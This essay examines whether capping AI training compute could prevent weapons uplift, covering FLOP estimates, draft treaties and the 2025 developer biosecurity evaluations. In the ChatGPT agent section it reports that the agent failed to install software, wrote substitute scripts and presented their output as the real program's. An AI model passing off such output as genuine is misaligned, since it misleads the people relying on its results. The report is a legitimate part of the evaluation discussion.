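# Capping AI training compute to prevent help with biological and chemical weapons

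## Training compute, weapons uplift and the idea of a cap

A training compute cap is a ban on training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Several groups have drafted treaties that would commit states to such a ban, with ceilings between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations. Many of the drafters mainly fear that people could lose control of very capable systems. Another reason for a cap is that a sufficiently capable model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and a limit on training might stop anyone from building that model. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), most treaty proposals on AI set a threshold for training compute and regulate whatever exceeds it.

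### Measuring a training run

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes text. The text is divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

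Outsiders can estimate the figure for most language models from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict the next token, the model performs two operations with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) published both numbers in the technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, because the design routes each token through a small selection of specialised parts. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so only they go into the formula. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

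6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate eighteen times too high. As a check, the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reports for the main run imply about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, a believable rate for processors one generation newer than the A100. The company put the full training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

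The formula covers only the main run. Developers then put a model through post-training, which is further training that sharpens its skills and shapes its behaviour. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, at about 1% of the main run in most cases, but their figure predates most "reasoning" models, for which developers use more compute at this stage. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler would still count only the main run, partly because nobody could re-measure the total after every later change to a model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, however, includes post-training in the total.

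Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of compute estimates. All the figures below except DeepSeek-V3's are Epoch's.

| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
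| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models; speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Company statements |

These numbers vary considerably in quality. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates that the Grok 4 training run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $490 million, but this estimate relies on public statements that Epoch describes as often vague.

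Grok 4 was the largest known model by training compute in September 2025. That month, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) opened a forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, on whether any training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A year later, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known model. This is weak evidence that growth had stopped, since leading developers seldom disclose their training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest run passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP around the middle of 2026.

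### Why regulators count operations

Training compute first became a regulatory threshold in October 2023, when a US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which remains in force, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

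A compute cap is attractive largely for practical reasons. Developers plan expensive runs in advance and can estimate their compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Large runs are also expensive, so a cap set at the right level spares universities and small companies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues single out compute among the inputs to AI as a good means of governing the models that use the most of it, but warn that such controls could centralise power over an important technology.

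A model's ability also rises roughly with its training compute. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. These relations are known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better on other tasks too, so a developer who uses less compute to stay under a legal limit, without better methods, gets a weaker model.

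Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. A particular skill can appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause it and how well a society can respond. For weapons, the content of the training text matters too, because one model's text may include a great deal of virology while that of another model trained with equal compute includes almost none.

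The relation between compute and ability also changes over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, and developers can use distillation to train a small model on a strong one's outputs with little compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra computation while a model answers could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length and samples many answers. Nobody has measured that hundredfold reduction for weapons-related skills, and Ord notes that a given model eventually stops benefiting from extra computation unless researchers find ways to raise the plateau. Still, existing legal thresholds do not count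 the computation a model uses to answer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called the relation between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected hard-coded thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler accept much of her premise but argue that she misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which should be to identify models that deserve a closer look.

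### From a threshold to a ceiling

Supporters of a cap cannot give that answer. A compute threshold is any number of FLOP above which some duty applies, such as reporting or testing. A cap is the strictest kind because it prohibits models above the line. Heim and Koessler want to use compute to select models for scrutiny, and tests of each model to decide what its developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and final the requirement attached to it should be. A cap attaches the most burdensome requirement to a crude measure. If a harmless model exceeds a reporting threshold, its developer loses time and money on paperwork and tests, but a cap would prevent anyone from having the model.

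A reasonable reply is that a cap acts before a dangerous model exists. Testing for dangerous abilities generally requires a model that already has them, and by then someone may steal it, or the tests may miss something. Heim and Koessler themselves allow precautionary measures at a compute threshold, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. However, *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that any training threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and if the models that developers can train below the threshold do not become dangerous.

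### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other help available. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body for the largest developers. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reports that members' safety policies have converged on much the same test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each company decides how much uplift is too much.

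In this debate, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, and an expert is a person or team with relevant professional training. Companies treat the two separately. In May 2025 Anthropic had one threshold for helping people with a basic science background and a higher one for substantially advancing state programmes that already employ expert teams. OpenAI's "High" level concerned helping novices create known threats, and its "Critical" level included helping experts develop new and highly dangerous ones.

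The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever else is publicly available. The baseline can determine how much uplift a model appears to give. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, 14 with a free downloadable model, and 15 with a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). The new model's uplift is ten percentage points compared with the search engine. Its marginal uplift, measured against what people can already use freely, is one percentage point.

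The marginal figure matters most for a cap, because banning a new model would leave freely available models in circulation. The baseline should therefore include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. But with a moving baseline, which compares each model only with the resources available at the time, every step can look small while the total help available becomes large. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum sees some value in using a fixed year as the baseline.

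### Why help with one stage may not yield a weapon

A weapons effort has four broad stages: planning, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and delivery. A language model supplies information, so it helps most obviously with planning. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the later stages are largely physical and depend on manual skill and experience that people rarely write down.

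Her argument rests on multiplying probabilities. If an effort has seven steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50% chance, the effort has about a 0.8% chance of success (0.5^7). A model that made one of those steps certain would raise that chance only to 1.6%.

The same arithmetic can also show a large effect. If a model lifted every step from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing them all would rise to about 8%, ten times where it started. If an expert team could manage six of the steps 95% of the time but the seventh only 10% of the time, help that raised the weak step to 50% would raise the overall chance from about 7% to 37%. The multiplication also assumes a single independent attempt at each step, but a patient group can try again, though this takes time and money and increases the risk of discovery. Olvera's point is a strong objection to inferring from a high score on planning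 questions that someone could build a weapon, but it applies much less to people who already have most of what they need.

### The argument in six steps

The case for a cap on these grounds consists of six claims.

1. **Models give uplift towards biological or chemical weapons.** Good answers in a written test are not enough; people with access to a model have to get further in the actual work.
2. **Uplift rises with training compute.** If it comes mostly from the choice of training data or from post-training, a limit on operations controls the wrong quantity.
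3. **A ceiling can sit below the dangerous level.** It comes too late if models under any line that states would accept already give dangerous help.
4. **Models under the ceiling will stay below that level.** Better algorithms, distillation, fine-tuning and retrieval (letting a model look up documents as it answers) could each carry a permitted model past it.
5. **Nothing cheaper works as well.** The rivals include removing hazardous material from training text, restricting access to certain abilities, and checks by the suppliers of biological materials.
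6. **The loss is worth bearing.** A ceiling on all large models also holds back the ones that would help with medicine and with defence against disease.

Modest doubts about each claim add up. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 26% chance. Some of the claims can also hold in part. For example, a ceiling that efficiency gains defeat after three years would still have provided three years of delay. And a supporter can fairly say that a one in four chance of preventing a man-made pandemic would justify a considerable sacrifice. The case then depends largely on how large the sacrifice is and whether some other measure would give the same protection with a smaller one.

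## Draft treaties that would cap training between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP

Draft treaties propose caps on training compute that differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. They also differ on whether existing models may stay in use, which matters a great deal if the concern is weapons.

### Five proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains the full text of a treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. States that joined would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and regulate those that took more than 10^21. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, and it makes no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have to switch off even GPT-4, and anyone who had downloaded Llama 3.1-405B would have to delete it. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year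 to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. The treaty would take effect sixty days after a second state ratified it, so two small countries could bring it into force without the United States or China.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a much higher training cap of 10^27 FLOP and compulsory registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP. It would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The training compute counted for a distilled model would include that of the larger model it was distilled from.

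Aguirre set the ceiling above the compute used to train any model known at the time. If training compute has kept growing at its recent pace, the largest runs have since exceeded it.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan Miotti later wrote with Tolga Bilge and two others, uses the same two figures. It would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25 FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of chip controls, registries and export rules that governments could use to stop any training run above a critical size. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit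 that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four of these proposals. The first row below comes from the 2023 treaty itself, because the paper's entry for Miotti refers to *A Narrow Path*.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Licensing or monitoring from | Limits on hardware |
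|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP a second, licence from 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP a second, reporting from 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (doubtful) | None listed | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips |

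The fourth row is probably wrong. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and describe it as an initial ceiling above which developers face closer scrutiny. They want governments to stop runs above some critical amount of compute, but they do not set that amount at 10^25 in that discussion. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the row may record what he and his co-authors had in mind. The figure may also have come from the campaign group PauseAI, which uses 10^25 in its own proposal and whose founder, Joep Meindertsma, also co-wrote the Pause Button paper.

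A treaty can also set a higher cap for one trusted developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes an earlier treaty by Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and the laboratory would itself be capped at 2.5 × 10^25. This design has some appeal for preventing weapons misuse because that danger depends on who can use a model, and a guarded laboratory could run a strong one for vaccine research without offering it to the public. It is less reassuring to people who fear that the model itself would escape control.

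### What the MIRI agreement would allow

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. For a run between those limits, the developer must first show an international technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site, and either country can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, must supply copies of the partly trained model on request, and must stop if the technical body sees worrying abilities and orders a pause.

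A company that wanted to train a model on medical scans with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would go through this process, though it might get approval more easily than most. The technical body can create carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. A carve-out can make approval the default for a run below 10^24 FLOP, or permit a larger run under supervision. The United States or China could veto any carve-out.

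The draft caps post-training separately, at 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and it lets people keep using such models, whatever their size. Grok 4, which was trained with about five hundred times the compute allowed by the main ceiling, could stay in use, and its developer could train it further in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP.

The monitoring threshold leaves a lot of room for fine-tuning. Training DeepSeek-V3 on another 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP (six times its 37 billion active parameters times the number of tokens). Monitoring starts at about 450 times that amount. Someone drafting a treaty mainly against weapons would have worried about this gap, since a little specialised training of an existing model might help an attacker more than a new general model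 would. The gap matters much less for preventing superintelligence, because nobody expects so little extra training to make DeepSeek-V3 superintelligent.

To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. A companion post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. This assumes that the chips always run at their peak rate, which they never do, so the real time would be longer. At that peak rate, the same chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. MIRI's staff concede that governments probably could not reliably police groups of chips this small.

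Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and they fear that without research controls people could eventually train a dangerous model on consumer computers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the burden would fall on few people, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. The restrictions would still have to last as long as the halt, potentially for decades.

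An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would control all this. Both would have to agree to any new decision. The head of the technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute instead because governments can measure it before training starts. According to MIRI, nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but researchers lack a reliable way to translate loss into an ability such as conducting AI research. The laws also hold algorithms and data quality fixed, while developers are improving both quickly. MIRI's staff therefore describe their figure of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this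 much compute would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

They set the figure low partly because they think current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. Among other evidence, they cite AI companies' statements that they could no longer rule out substantial help to novices trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and anecdotes that AI is speeding up research inside those companies. They also wanted to allow for delay, since they imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after they wrote. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years later would match one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing.

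The resulting ceiling is low by the standards of 2025, when a run of that size cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's staff did not think even the largest models of the time were dangerous in the sense that concerned them. They wanted new models to stay below that frontier because they could not tell how far above it the danger began, and they compared this to driving through fog towards a cliff.

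A wide margin makes sense for superintelligence if one mistake could be final and nobody can safely test for the danger by building the system. The argument is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, because researchers can measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti that they design tests clear enough to justify a decision such as pausing development. He gives the hypothetical example of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Governments could use the results of such tests, done with harmless substitutes, to raise or lower a weapons-based cap. Miotti and Wasil would reject this approach because they think developers should have to produce evidence of safety before governments have to produce evidence of danger.

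The remark about novices also doesn't fit the agreement's terms well. If existing models already give novices substantial help, the agreement doesn't remove that help, because everyone may keep using those models. If existing models fall well short of that, the remark gives little reason to forbid new models trained with the same amount of compute. The remark best supports a ceiling below the frontier if current models are just short of the dangerous level, because better algorithms could then make a new 10^25 FLOP model dangerous even though the old 10^25 FLOP models are safe. But that argument depends on a fairly exact claim about how capable current models are, and a company's statement that it cannot rule something out does not establish that claim.

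### How much of each case rests on weapons

Weapons appear in all four of the full texts discussed above, and in none of them are they the main reason for the cap.

In the introduction to the 2023 treaty, Miotti cites testimony that year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that systems capable of enabling biological weapons were likely within two to three years. The preamble recognises "human misuse" as a source of risk alongside uncontrolled AI, but the operative articles never mention biological or chemical weapons. They ban superintelligence and AI with human-level general ability by name, along with other "highly dangerous" systems. A government could read "highly dangerous" to include a model that helps with weapons, but the text gives no test for identifying one.

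Aguirre comes closest to rejecting the weapons argument for a cap. He proposes compute limits to prevent runaway superintelligence, and treats chemical weapons as a separate problem that controllable AI tools would pose even with the limits in place. He notes that someone with enough money can already try to hire chemists, but has to find people willing to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may well be enough to keep AI from filling that role, provided that developers manage access responsibly and governments strictly limit what anyone can release for public download. He also suggests that an expert virology system should face tighter regulation because of its subject matter rather than its compute, even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

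Al Ramiah and colleagues list the acceleration of biological and chemical weapons as one of several risks, along with disinformation, cyberattacks, economic disruption and loss of human control. They do not estimate how much each contributes or derive a compute cap from any of them.

Scher and colleagues are the most explicit. They write that a halt is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI for weapons, and they treat reducing that risk as an additional benefit that might persuade governments unmoved by the main argument. They do cite biological weapons in answering the objection that society could build defences and adapt, as it has with other technologies. They reply that attack may be far cheaper than defence in some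 fields, possibly including biology. This is a fair point about biology and supports strong measures against biological weapons in general, but it doesn't show that limiting the training of all large models is the right measure.

*A Narrow Path* belongs in the same group, since Aguirre describes its aims as similar to his own. A state that wanted a cap to prevent help with weapons could reuse the mechanisms in these drafts, but it could not simply adopt one of their ceilings. Each ceiling is based on a guess about superintelligence, and a model could become useful to a weapons-maker at a lower or higher level of compute.

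### Two weapons conventions, one with inspectors

States have agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons themselves, in two treaties that work differently. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets.

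The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a standing inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, which inspectors then visit. By July 2023 the inspectorate had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, but no member has ever demanded one. Inspection also has limits. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

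Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their version is easier to block. Their Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the draft article is worded, either the United States or China could prevent an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country verify the other's conduct independently, using satellites and other intelligence methods.

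The two conventions differ partly for physical reasons. Making chemical weapons in military quantities requires industrial plants and leaves stockpiles that inspectors can count, whereas a biological programme can start from a tiny sample and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. A compute cap could resemble either case, depending on the ceiling. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites become unreliable at spotting sites with fewer than about 10,000 such chips. At the same percentage of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that large.

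A cap of 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to verify but may allow models that can help with biological or chemical weapons. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is more likely to prevent this, but enforcing it means finding installations that could fit in an ordinary commercial building. MIRI's staff acknowledge that a higher threshold would be easier to monitor, but say they chose not to weigh this heavily.

Both conventions also require members to outlaw the same acts by private individuals, which is harder to enforce than a ban on state arsenals. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A compute cap could add to the conventions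 by withholding a possible source of help from people whom no inspector is watching. But it would do less to hinder someone like the FBI's suspect, who already had the training, the laboratory and the material, than people who have none of these.

### Bringing in the United States and China

Each of these ceilings would fail if a major developer could move its training elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without worldwide enforcement, the halt would last until the next competitor arrived, probably a couple of years later. Their agreement therefore starts with those two governments, which would press others to join using access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. The draft allows members to disrupt the projects of states or groups that persisted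 in building superintelligence.

Aguirre would begin with the United States, which would ask companies that operate there or use American-made chips to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP, while warning other countries that the runs might resume if they did not follow. He expects this to be workable because a few firms dominate the chip industry and could build the limits into their hardware. His ceiling would also require less of everyone at first, because it is above the existing frontier. MIRI's ceiling would require the leading companies in both countries to stop training the kind of model they compete on, and its drafters accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

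The two governments might agree more easily about weapons than about superintelligence. They could disagree entirely about whether AI will escape human control and still share an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. But a government that joins for this reason has no need to accept the treaty's other terms. It could support controls on dangerous biological work, or on the public release of certain models, and keep training its own large models in private. A state confident of its own security might even think a powerful model would help its defences more than its enemies.

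Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They therefore outline a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full agreement. The early stages would require little political sacrifice, and developers could keep training larger models during those stages.

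## Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and the developers' warnings of 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, all with extra safeguards, because each company could no longer rule out that its model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. None of the companies claimed to have shown that its model gave such help. This matters because MIRI's staff cite such warnings in defending their ceiling, and the first step in the case for a cap is that models give uplift in the actual work.

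### Claude Opus 4 and the 2.53-fold score

Anthropic's safety policy sets protections, called AI Safety Levels, according to what a model can do. Level 3 (ASL-3) is for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. Level 4 is for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic was still determining whether Opus 4 needed Level 3 when it released the model. The company could not rule this out because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons.

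The test results are in Claude Opus 4's system card, the report Anthropic published alongside the model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times the control group's average.

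Anthropic's analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more, or a gain of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out Level 3. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

Groups this small cannot place a model reliably on one side of 2.8. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on the averages for Opus 4 and the control group. Even on the generous assumption that this margin is only the spread between individual participants, with nine people in each group the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 1.8 and 3.6. With the control group at 25%, a perfect score would have meant an uplift of 4 times, or 75 points, which is still below the upper threshold. The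 trial could therefore have cleared Opus 4, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's own measure.

The score also measures uplift over basic internet resources, although people in 2025 could already use other AI models. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times in an earlier trial. The ratio of the two figures suggests that plans written with Opus 4 were about 65% better than those written with Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic ran the two trials at different times.

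Other results were more concerning. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also gave the model two long computer-based virology tasks. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out the Level 3 threshold and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the second. However, the first task involved only designs and written protocols, with no laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in its tests translated to the real world, and that specialists disagreed about how much of a barrier a lack of hands-on skill is.

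### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, but can also browse the web, operate software and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Some press coverage left out this qualification. Fortune (2025), for example, told readers the rating meant that the model can give novices meaningful assistance.

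None of the seven sets of tests that OpenAI lists compared people with and without the model. Some measured the accuracy of the model's answers, and others relied on specialists' judgement. On 108 questions about faults in laboratory procedures, the model did better than its predecessors but worse than the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models.

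Eight people from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also tried the agent. They found it roughly level with o3, but better at tasks where searching through many documents helped. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. It was less reliable with specialist software. In one test, the agent failed to install a design program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it had come from the program.

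OpenAI then invited seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help people significantly, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Someone at undergraduate level would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The specialists worried about a novice with resources and persistence, but they expected the model to be most helpful to people with more training than a novice as OpenAI defined the term.

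OpenAI chose "High" anyway because its previous models were already "on the cusp". It reasoned that a series of individually minor improvements could carry a model across the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a moving baseline, but it justifies caution without measuring how much ChatGPT agent can help a novice. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the agent scored much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. It also identifies a more lasting change, which is that OpenAI's case for a model's safety rested for the first time on its safeguards, whereas previously the company could argue that its models lacked the dangerous abilities.

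### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds. A model reaches the higher one, the "critical capability level", if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with someone who uses no generative AI. The lower one, the alert threshold, indicates that a model may be approaching the critical level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold and that more evaluation was needed to determine whether it had reached the critical level. Google DeepMind added safeguards because it could not rule out that it had.

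The alert rested mainly on expert opinion. Google DeepMind asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through selected attack scenarios and estimate how much Deep Think would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but judged that it was substantially more helpful than web searches in some parts of the process. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark that Google used, though the company considers the knowledge those questions test necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm.

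Outside testers were more guarded in their interim view. They found the model's answers specific and sometimes usable, but with occasional inaccuracies that only an expert would notice. Such errors matter most to novices, who cannot spot them.

### How far to trust the warnings

All three companies tested knowledge, plans and computer work. Google DeepMind noted that carrying out such an attack is prone to failure and requires restricted materials and specialised skills. A better plan may lead to better laboratory work, but only a laboratory trial can show whether it does.

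Each company also set its own threshold, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published the day Opus 4 launched, emphasised that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for these models. Deloitte, SecureBio and other outside groups took part in the testing, which gives some protection against overly favourable conclusions. But Anthropic withheld certain results and Google withheld its attack scenarios because publishing them could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions.

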